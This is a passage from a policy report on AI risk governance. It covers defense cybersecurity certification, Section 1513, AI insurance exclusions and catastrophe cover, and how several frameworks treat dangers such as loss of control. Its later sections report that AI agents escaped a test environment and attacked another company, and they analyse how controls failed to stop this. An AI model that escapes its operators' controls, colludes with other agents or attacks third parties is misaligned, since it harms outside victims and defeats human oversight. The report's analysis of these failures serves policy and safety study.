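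Department officials told GAO that they could manage such problems by waiving the requirement, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. The department's staff were not ready either. By September 2025, only 267 had completed the introductory course, while the program office's goal implied about 113,000.

### The July 2026 suspension

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War (2026) suspended Phase II, four months before it was due to begin, but left self-assessments in force. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside certification requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change.

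The department's main reason was cost. In 2021 it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration has more recently estimated that certification can cost a small firm about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The higher figure probably includes much of the preparation. If so, part of it covers security that DFARS 252.204-7012 has required of contractors since 2017, and suspending certification should save that money only for contractors that had been ignoring the clause.

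Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, offered a second argument: "Compliance doesn't equal security." She said an assessment captures only one moment and that CMMC did nothing for factory-floor machinery, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Her office's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and she said over half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform. Katie Arrington, who previously held Davies's job, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard.

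Davies is right that a certificate can go out of date the week after an assessor issues it, but self-assessments are also done only occasionally, and they are easier to get wrong. The shortage of assessors is a stronger argument for a pause.

A task force was due to report by mid-September. In the meantime, the department would use a top-ten list of security basics as a practical benchmark, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by October 27 the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems.

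Contractors can still face False Claims Act suits during the pause. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a briefing for contractors, argues that the program now depends even more on accurate self-assessments, because each one comes with a signed statement to the government.

### Why the Pentagon kept Revision 2

DFARS 252.204-7012 originally required contractors to follow whichever edition of SP 800-171 was in effect when the department issued the solicitation, so each new edition would automatically apply to new contracts. The department ended this automatic adoption when a new edition was about to change the requirements.

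On May 2, 2024, twelve days before NIST published Revision 3, the department issued a class deviation requiring contractors to follow Revision 2 instead. GSA later used the same shortcut for its AI clause. As Mondaq's *US DoD Issues Class Deviation Delaying DFARS Implementation* explains, the deviation would last until the department rescinded it.

Without the deviation, contractors would have had almost no time to prepare for solicitations issued after May 14. Lockheed Martin told suppliers in *Cyber DFARS, NIST SP 800-171 DOD Class Deviation* (2024) that the move to Revision 3 would be "a significant undertaking for the industry." The Defense Department also needed time to update its own supporting systems, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*.

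CMMC made the problem worse because its proposed rule named Revision 2. *Crisis Averted*, by Summit 7, a company that sells compliance services, points out that contractors would have had to implement Revision 3 to obey the clause while maintaining Revision 2 to earn a certificate. A grace period of a year or more would have postponed this conflict, but the department would have had to rewrite the CMMC rule to end it.

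In *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), the law firm Wiley described the deviation as the department retaking control of its contractors' requirements. Under the original clause, NIST could change the duties of thousands of companies by publishing a document. The department has good reason to want the final decision on such changes, especially when it will bear some of the cost through higher prices.

Revision 3 has 97 requirements, fewer than Revision 2, partly because NIST merged some of the old ones. It adds material on risks from suppliers and leaves blanks for agencies to fill, such as how many failed logins should lock an account. The department published its choices for those blanks in April 2025, which suggests it intended to adopt Revision 3 eventually.

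The Defense Department has not yet adopted the replacement for Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171. The final CMMC rule names Revision 2, and the DoD CIO website confirms that the department is enforcing it during the suspension. Officials from the accreditation body told GAO that even after the rules change, updating the training and exams for assessors could take up to a year. Contractors are therefore still working to a standard that NIST issued in February 2020, almost seven years ago, and replaced two and a half years ago.

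This is clearer evidence of lock-in than anything in the state AI laws, and it arose because the department replaced a dynamic reference with a static one. The harm is probably modest so far, because the two editions overlap heavily and contractors can adopt the newer safeguards as well. But a company that has paid for certification under Revision 2 has little legal reason to spend more, and as more companies are certified, the industry has more reason to resist a change.

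Civilian agencies may soon require Revision 3 before the Pentagon does. In June 2026 the council that writes government-wide purchasing rules issued an updated proposal on CUI, which NCMBC describes as moving toward Revision 3. The proposal would extend standard CUI protections to many civilian contractors for the first time, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). If it becomes final while the Pentagon keeps its current version, a company that sells to both could have to meet two versions of the standard, which the 2024 deviation was meant to prevent.

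### What certification achieved

There is good evidence that contractors were insecure before CMMC, but very little on whether CMMC made them safer. The inspector general's 2019 finding covers the period before the program. GAO's 2026 audit examined the department's planning and did not test contractors' networks. Because the department suspended Phase II before it began, most contractors never had to pass an outside assessment. Those that already had certificates got them before the deadline, so they were probably better prepared than most.

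Surveys from the summer and fall of 2026 had mixed results. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which both sell products or services to these contractors. Its headline indicates that confidence in compliance grew faster than the ability to prove it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a Redspin survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, and their security spending had largely stayed the same. Redspin sells assessments, and companies that care about certification are more likely to answer its questions. Still, some contractors may continue because their larger customers expect a certificate regardless of what the Pentagon does.

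The MORSECORP case may be the best argument for outside checks. A consultant scored the company 246 points lower than it had scored itself. One company is weak evidence about the average contractor, but the self-assessment system had not revealed the error in the 18 months before the consultant arrived.

A useful test would compare certified contractors with similar uncertified ones on breaches or the results of surprise inspections. The pause gives the department a chance to run one, since it can still send its own assessors to selected companies.

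### Section 1513, a "CMMC for AI"

*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, May 2024) draws lessons for enforcing AI risk standards from cybersecurity purchasing rules. Congress took a similar approach, for a narrower purpose, in Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. The section orders the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then require contractors to follow it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls this an important first for the annual defense law.

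The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. It protects model weights, source code, training data, details of training methods and even the software used to evaluate a system's trustworthiness. The risks it names are:

- insider threats and other risks to or from the department's workforce;
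- counterfeit parts and poisoned training data in the supply chain;
- deliberate tampering with AI systems; and
- theft or accidental exposure of systems or data.

The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The department must, as far as feasible, draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-171, and build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC. The section does not mention the AI RMF, which is not part of that series.

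The most capable AI systems get priority, and the strictest requirements for them must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and military operations. That is a demanding standard for a commercial AI company. It could also benefit the public, because a developer that stores one set of weights for all its customers would have to protect those weights for everyone. The reach of these requirements depends on whether buying access to a commercial model counts as acquiring it, which the section does not specify.

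But the section also requires the department to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and to tailor its rules to what each contractor does. It sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, only for a status update to Congress, which was due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026.

The department does not appear to have published a framework or a proposed contract clause. Four weeks after the update was due, it suspended the outside certification that an AI version of CMMC would most naturally rely on. It could still write the requirements and let AI companies assess themselves, with the False Claims Act as the main check. Freshfields expects the pattern of cybersecurity settlements to repeat in defense AI.

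A companion provision, section 1512, gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its own AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). For fiscal 2027, a House Armed Services Committee draft includes a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The reports could help the department learn which requirements work. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December.

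Section 1513 could eventually give contractors specific requirements that an assessor can check, which the AI RMF cannot do. But the risks it lists come mainly from people who steal, expose or tamper with AI. It does not mention a system that escapes its operator's controls, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, so the department could add that risk without returning to Congress.

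## Insurance underwriting

Liability insurance is nearly a requirement for doing business, since large customers often refuse to buy from suppliers without it. Insurers could therefore demand good AI risk management, much as the Pentagon demands good computer security. So far, most of their visible activity has been excluding AI from ordinary policies, whether or not a company follows the AI RMF or any other framework. Standards matter more in the small market for dedicated AI insurance.

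### How an insurer sets conditions

Underwriting is how an insurer decides whether to cover a customer, on what terms and at what price. It usually starts with an application form. An employer that screens job applicants with AI might have to state whether it tests the software for bias, who can switch the software off and which risk framework the employer follows. The insurer can then refuse cover, require a missing safeguard, raise the premium or the deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays), or exclude specific risks from the policy.

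The answers matter again after a loss. An insurer can generally rescind a policy, meaning cancel it from the start, if the customer got it with a false statement that affected the insurer's decision. In 2022 Travelers sued to rescind a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multifactor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers alleged that the company used it only to protect the firewall. The company agreed to the rescission within two months of the suit. As in federal contracting, a claim to follow the AI RMF would be harder to disprove than a claim to use multifactor authentication.

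Insurers can change their conditions at every renewal, but they influence only companies that want their policies, and a customer that dislikes one insurer's terms can try another. Insurers also want to reduce the claims they pay, which is a narrower goal than reducing harm. In Ohio, for example, where following a listed cybersecurity framework can defeat a tort claim, an insurer has reason to prefer a listed framework even if an unlisted one would protect data better.

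### Exclusions for generative AI

Ordinary policies used to cover many AI losses without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving AI, and a technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy could pay for faulty software. Lawyers call this coverage "silent AI." *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers realized that their standard policies covered hacking losses they had never priced.

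Verisk's Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001) writes the standard forms on which most American general liability policies are based. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could use from January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own, broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

| Exclusion | Type of policy | What it removes |
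|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, E&O, fiduciary | Losses from using or developing AI, including from the company's own AI policies and procedures |

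The forms are very short. CG 40 48, published as the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is a single page that removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI and defines the term. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate loses the same cover as one that has never considered AI risk. Public bodies influenced only the definition, which Verisk based on sources from government and the national association of state insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk borrowed none of the practices that public frameworks recommend.

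That definition, quoted in Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, covers any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses." An insurer might argue that a score from a résumé-screening tool is a "response." The link between the AI and the injury can also be slight. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor that uses AI for only one cost estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, but no leading case has yet interpreted these exclusions.

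Insurers have filed the exclusions with state regulators quickly. Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings through July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. According to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use Verisk's forms or their own versions by April.

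The count doesn't fully support that article's headline. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, and one insurer can create dozens of records by filing in every state, so 2,369 records could correspond to many more policies or far fewer. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September.

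Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that an underwriter who cannot exclude one uncertain risk might refuse to insure the customer at all. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Both arguments are plausible, and competition among insurers may decide how common exclusions become. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects most types of policy to gain some AI exclusion, but that some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium instead.

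Excluding AI losses from a policy can still make a company more careful, because the company has to pay for those losses itself. This works only if the company knows about the exclusion and has enough money to lose. If a small contractor goes bankrupt after an accident, the injured person may get very little.

### Dedicated AI cover

When insurers began excluding cyber risks, businesses could buy separate cyber policies. Rosanes reported in August that "admitted" insurers offered contractors no such replacement for AI coverage. States license these insurers and usually review their policy forms. New kinds of coverage often start with specialty insurers outside that system.

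Munich Re has sold specialty cover for the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a startup that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy covering claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Underwriters of such policies need a measured level of performance to define what counts as a failure, so tests of the particular model are more useful to them than general conformity with the AI RMF.

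The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover most closely to a published standard. The startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding. It wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and offers liability cover to companies that sell agents and to their customers. Companies with better audit results get better terms, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Traditional insurers back the policy, which covers financial losses from hallucinations (false statements by the AI) and leaked data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

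That is a narrow set of risks compared with what the new exclusions remove. A voice company's false answers might cost customers money often enough for an insurer to learn from the losses.

### AIUC-1 as a private standard

AIUC attached the July 2026 edition of AIUC-1 to its *Response to Consultation*, a reply to an international financial regulator. The edition has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. Many are more specific than the AI RMF. Five require outside experts to test a company's system at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its intended scope, hallucinations, unsafe use of other software, and any other risks the company has identified.

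AIUC-1 still leaves some important choices to the company. The company grades the severity of its risks according to its own risk tolerance, as it would under the AI RMF. Several requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users intervene while the system is running.

AIUC-1's requirement on catastrophic misuse is weaker than its title suggests. A company must have or document safeguards against the use of its system for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main evidence is the model developer's own test results, and monitoring for attempts to build weapons is optional. This makes some sense for a company that builds a customer service agent on another company's model and has no biologists. But an insurer that relies on this evidence is trusting the developer's results without checking them.

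AIUC revises its standard much more often than NIST revises its frameworks. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), published by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes quarterly reviews and a January 2026 revision that clarified requirements and added controls for voice systems. AIUC issued another edition in July. NIST's AI RMF is still in its first edition after almost four years.

The changes look modest. AIUC-1 had 50 requirements in February and 51 in July, and AIUC merged two older requirements into others early in the year. AIUC added the voice controls a month before it announced its policy for a voice company, which suggests that the standard follows its customers' needs. That keeps the standard relevant, but customers could also press AIUC to drop a requirement they find expensive, and no public body would have to approve the change.

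AIUC's roles could also affect its judgment. It accredits the outside auditors, runs the recurring technical tests itself and issues the certificate. According to Mindgard, it also prices the insurance and keeps a commission, while another insurer is liable for the claims. AIUC would suffer if its partners lost money on its advice, but it has less at stake than a company paying claims from its own funds. It acknowledges its commercial interest and says certificates should "inform, and never substitute for," an institution's own judgment.

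Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test results as well as the certificate, which reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests checking whether the seller is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and the ISO standard covers how the seller manages its AI.

### Whether insurance makes customers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works at AIUC, which did not fund the research.

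Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI insurance, and the evidence from it is mixed. Trout finds that insurers price ordinary cyber risks fairly well, with premiums typically between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit (the most the insurer will pay). A few large insurers also model attacks and help customers prevent them. But this evidence mainly shows that insurers can run a profitable business, which they could do without making anyone safer.

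Some evidence suggests that the safeguards insurers ask about are useful. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, matched organizations' answers to a security questionnaire with data on cyber claims. Organizations that used hardening techniques, such as switching off features they did not need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident. Those that used multifactor authentication were only 1.4 times less likely. These are correlations, and organizations that harden their systems probably do other things well too. The analysis also did not compare insured and uninsured companies, so it does not show whether underwriters caused anyone to adopt the safeguards.

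Skeptics cite insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. An insurer that pays to make its customers safer also risks losing them to a competitor, which can then offer them a lower premium.

Some of the best evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White, whose 2011 study Trout cites, followed individual facilities over 14 years. When one state closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks and owners had to turn to private insurers, leaks fell by more than 20%. Private insurers had reason to charge more for old tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them. However, the study compared private insurance with a public fund that did not price risk this way, not with having no insurance. Studies of smaller, more frequent pollution found that insurance had weak benefits or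 even did harm.

### The case for insurers as regulators

Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that government regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments. On this view, insurance is a third option that can change with the technology. An insurer also loses money if it misjudges a risk, which may not be true of a standards body.

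Nuclear power is Trout's most encouraging example. American Nuclear Insurers covers only that industry, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and bases part of each premium on the results. Trout argues that a specialized insurer with few competitors has more reason to invest in safety because it keeps more of the benefit. Mutual insurers, which are owned by their customers, also tend to be good at preventing losses.

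AI is in some ways harder to insure than a nuclear plant. Insurers have very little loss history, and AI changes so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. Trout points out that when insurers lack data, they can model how a disaster would happen, as they do for nuclear accidents. They have priced such risks fairly well when they knew what to look for, but the September 11 attacks caught them unprepared, and affordable terrorism cover then became hard to find.

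AI can also cause many losses at once. Lyons describes a faulty AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products, leading to thousands of claims instead of one. Thousands of companies might also use the same model and discover the same flaw on the same day. Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, so that everyone's premiums can cover the few who have losses. AIUC concedes that a shared standard could worsen the problem if everyone relies on the same tests and those tests miss a danger.

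Negligence law may discourage insurers from raising the standard of care. Courts often judge care by what others in the industry do, so a liability insurer gains by bringing careless customers up to the usual standard. But it may lose by raising that standard, because all its other customers would then have to meet the higher one. Trout concludes that under negligence law insurers will "help raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar." Strict liability would remove this problem, since insurers would pay for harm even when their customers had followed the usual practice.

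### When the loss is larger than the policy

The worst AI disasters would cause losses far larger than any insurance policy would cover. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, and they limit what the insurer pays for a single error. Trout estimates that even a company with several very large policies could get at most about $20 billion of cover in total.

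Suppose a developer has that much insurance and $80 billion in assets. Its AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, for which the developer is fully liable. The insurer pays first, and the developer then pays until it has nothing left. The expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability, or $500 million a year.

| Who bears the loss | Share of the $500 billion | Expected cost per year | Share of expected loss |
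|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $20 billion | $20 million | 4% |
| Developer's owners | $80 billion | $80 million | 16% |
| Victims, or the government if it helps them | $400 billion | $400 million | 80% |

A premium that exactly matched the insurer's risk, before expenses and profit, would be $20 million a year, or 4% of the total expected loss of $500 million. A new safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the total expected loss by $250 million a year, but would save the insurer only $10 million and the developer's owners $40 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, twice that combined saving, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, even with a fully accurate premium.

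The insurer and the developer would have even less financial reason to adopt a safeguard that made the disaster smaller. If it cut the damage from $500 billion to $200 billion, expected losses would fall by $300 million a year. But neither company would save anything, because the insurer would still pay its full $20 billion and the developer would still go bankrupt.

The actual premium might be much higher than $20 million. Trout expects insurers to demand more than 10% of the policy limit for catastrophic AI risks, if they offer cover at all. That would be at least $2 billion here, four times the expected loss to everyone, but most of it would reflect the insurer's uncertainty. A developer could perhaps earn a large discount by letting the insurer inspect its systems and reduce that uncertainty, which may be the most useful thing insurance could do for safety at this scale.

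In 2025 Trout thought that an unexpected $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI startups, but probably not companies such as Google and Microsoft. The leading startups have grown a lot since then, so insurable losses from a disaster now threaten their survival less. Uninsurable losses could still ruin them, and no policy can compensate anyone for human extinction.

### Compulsory insurance and a government backstop

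Developers have little reason to buy catastrophe cover voluntarily if the premium is high and much of the damage would fall on others. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, argues for making this cover compulsory. If every developer had to buy it, insurers would not be left with only the riskiest customers. Insurers would also probably have to pool their money to offer such large policies, which would stop them from competing by offering lax conditions.

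Trout argues in a later paper that the design of an insurance mandate matters a lot. A poor mandate would cover many companies and many small harms, with limits of around $100 million and plenty of room for exclusions. Insurers would compete for the new business and might never seriously examine the catastrophic risks. Trout prefers a mandate that applies to a few major developers and covers only catastrophes, with high limits and preferably a single mutual insurer. It would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because no outsider checks the work of a developer that insures itself.

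*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, criticizes most proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) because they let developers choose and pay the body that assesses them. Developers also pay insurers, but an insurer has to cover losses if its assessment is wrong. This gives it a stronger reason than an IVO has to assess risk accurately, but only up to the policy limit, because the insurer doesn't pay for losses beyond that.

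A government backstop could extend the incentive. The nuclear industry has a version of this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act's current rules, plant operators buy private insurance for the first part of a loss and share the next part among themselves. The law caps their total liability, which made nuclear power easier to finance but means operators would not pay the full cost of the worst possible accident.

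Trout suggests that the government could instead charge each AI developer a risk-based premium to cover disasters too large for private insurers. In the example above, a fair premium for the remaining $400 billion would be $400 million a year. The safeguard that reduced the damage to $200 billion would cut that premium by $300 million, which would give the developer a good reason to pay for the safeguard. A flat tax per developer would not create this incentive, and Trout considers funds financed by flat taxes, such as the federal one for oil spills, the worst form of insurance for encouraging care.

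The premium would be hard to set. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the fair price would fall to $40 million, and nobody can yet tell those two risks apart with much confidence. The government would also need its own way to decide which developer was safer. This would require tests of what the models can do and whether the safeguards work, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not settle the question.

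## What the frameworks require for advanced AI systems

The frameworks that laws and insurers rely on differ in how fully they cover disasters that could exceed any insurance policy. NIST's AI RMF is general enough to apply to almost any danger. Its Generative AI Profile, which Texas law names, covers weapons and cyberattacks but leaves out the speculative risks of future systems. A European code addresses those risks most directly, but none of the American laws described so far refers to it.

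### The Generative AI Profile's twelve risks

NIST published the Profile in July 2024 on the orders of President Biden. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation: false statements that a system presents with confidence
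3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy: leaks and misuse of personal data
5. Environmental impacts, mainly from the computing power that AI uses
6. Harmful bias or homogenization: discrimination, or outputs that are too uniform
7. Human-AI configuration: problems in how people relate to a system, such as trusting it too much
8. Information integrity: misinformation and disinformation
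9. Information security: easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children
12. Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has properly checked

Weapons and information security are the risks most obviously connected to large disasters. Most of the others concern what a system writes or draws and how people respond to it. The public working group that advised NIST focused on governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). Dozens of the Profile's suggested actions deal with provenance. These could help against deepfakes but would do little about a model that can help design a virus.

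NIST limited the Profile to risks that already had evidence behind them and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems." That was a reasonable way to keep the document practical, but some of the evidence it relied on is now old. On biological weapons, NIST cited research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine, but the models tested are now more than two years old.

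### How NIST words its suggested actions

The Profile contains more than 200 suggested actions, each attached to a subcategory of the AI RMF. Many begin with "establish," "document" or "verify." They describe the kind of work a company should do but rarely specify how well it should be done.

One of NIST's strongest recommendations is that, before developing a highly capable model, a company should have a plan for testing it periodically for dangerous abilities related to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and a policy for responding to the results. Planning this early matters because a developer that starts testing only at release may already have a dangerous model on its servers. But NIST does not specify which tests to use or what result should stop the project.

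Two developers can both have a test plan and a response policy but take very different precautions. For example, one has outside biologists test its model every month, and will stop training if the model helps them past certain steps in making a virus. The other has an employee ask the model 20 questions once a year and has promised to discuss any worrying answers.

Other actions also leave the hard decision to the company. It should plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, but it decides which risks are unacceptable. It should also set its own minimum thresholds for approving a release. It should verify that its systems "properly handle" requests that could lead to cyberattacks or weapons, which presumably means refusing many of them, though NIST does not specify.

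Some of the actions would still be very valuable if companies carried them out well. These include independent evaluations proportionate to the risk and protection for whistleblowers who report a danger to the public. But each organization decides which actions apply to it.

### Five dangers in five frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial guide, explains that companies can use the code to show compliance with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An audit has a similar role in injury suits under California's SB 813.

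The code's safety and security chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk," broadly the most capable models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, these developers must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

The table compares how five frameworks treat five dangers. Loss of control means people can no longer direct a system or shut it down. AI-automated research means AI does the work of AI researchers, which could improve models faster than anyone can test them. "Named" means the framework mentions the danger. "General" means broader wording would cover the danger if the company recognized it. The AIUC-1 entries follow LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary of the January 2026 edition.

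| Danger | AI RMF | Generative AI Profile | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | General: stop development if "catastrophic risks are present" | Named: first of the twelve risks | General: assess effects on individuals and societies | Named: safeguards against catastrophic misuse | Named: one of four risks to assess every time |
| Cyberattack | General: security covers "abuse or misuse" of a model | Named: "automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities" | General: same duty | Named: safeguards against cyber misuse | Named: one of the four |
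| Loss of control | General: be able to shut down or modify a system that behaves unexpectedly | General: set criteria for deactivating a system | General: same duty | General: restrict what an agent can access and do | Named: one of the four |
| AI-automated research | General: have procedures for a "previously unknown risk" | Absent: NIST left out speculative risks | General: same duty | Absent | Named as a capability that can create risk |
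| Failures among many interacting agents | General: risk can come from "interactions with other AI systems" | General: many users of one model may suffer the same failure | General: same duty | General: the limits apply to each agent | Named as collusion or conflict between models |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same entry in every row because it requires an assessment of effects on people and societies, which is broad enough to include all five dangers. An auditor could ask a developer why its assessment ignored weapons, but the standard does not specifically list weapons as something to check.

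The AI RMF also names none of the five. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap for the largest developers, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control.

Only the EU code names all five, but it does not treat them equally. The chapter's text, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists automated AI research as a capability that can create systemic risk and collusion between models as a harmful tendency. Developers have to consider both lists when they look for risks, but neither item is among the four risks they must assess every time.

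The code names dangers but leaves developers that sign it to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as a company does under the AI RMF. They must use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead, and they must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market. Those reports give the office a chance to object to weak criteria, and no agency has that chance under the AI RMF.

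The code also has an unusual safeguard against going out of date. Signatories recognize that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. A developer that used the best tests of 2025 in 2027 could therefore fall short, even if nobody had revised the code. This safeguard is weak, however, if the whole industry's tests are poor.

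The chapter covers companies that develop models, not other companies that build systems with them. A business that runs hundreds of agents on someone else's model would have no duties under the chapter, so AIUC-1 suits such a business better.

### Applying the frameworks to the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The incident involved at least three of the five dangers: a cyberattack, a loss of control and many agents acting together. It is therefore a good case for examining what the frameworks would have required beforehand, whether or not OpenAI was following any of them.

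The table imagines a company that conformed to all five and still had a similar incident.

| Provision | What the company did beforehand | How the incident happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, on deactivating systems | Gave someone the means and responsibility to shut down agents that misbehave | That person did not find out in time |
| Generative AI Profile, on outside networks | Studied how its agents interact with external networks | The study concentrated on content provenance, the only example NIST gives |
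| Generative AI Profile, on safety measures | Regularly tested whether anyone could get around them | The tests covered users trying to trick a single agent, not agents working together |
| ISO/IEC 42001, on remaining risk | Assessed the risk and had management approve what was left | Management approved a risk that the assessment had underestimated |
| AIUC-1, on agents' actions | Restricted its agents' tools and had outsiders test the limits every three months | The certificate covered a product for customers, not an internal experiment |
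| EU code, on loss of control | Assessed the risk and judged it acceptable | The company's criteria were too loose |

Two passages in the AI RMF might even have misled the company. In the first, NIST suggests that systems designed to interact only with other computers, and trained on non-sensitive data, may deserve a lower initial priority than systems that deal with people. Agents in a sealed test environment could easily seem to fit that description, though NIST adds that such systems still need regular assessment because they can affect safety indirectly. The second passage calls for monitoring a system's behavior "when in production," and an internal test comes before production.

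A careful company would probably have done better with these frameworks than without them. Someone asked to study the agents' contact with outside networks might have noticed a way out, and a rehearsed shutdown could have ended the attack sooner. But a careless company could have produced similar records and, if a state had offered an Ohio-style defense for AI, presented them in court. Hugging Face would then have had to challenge judgments that the frameworks leave to the company.

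The EU code would have been the hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone. It requires developers to assess loss of control, and its safety commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release. A regulator reviewing the assessment could have asked how the company knew that the test environment was secure. The code also commits developers to tracking serious incidents and reporting them without undue delay. That would not have prevented the attack, but it might have helped other developers avoid a similar one.

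### Do process standards certify paperwork?

Critics of process standards argue that these standards reward good documents more reliably than they produce safe systems. Choi makes a version of this argument, noting that a company can often adopt a NIST framework by writing up what it already does.

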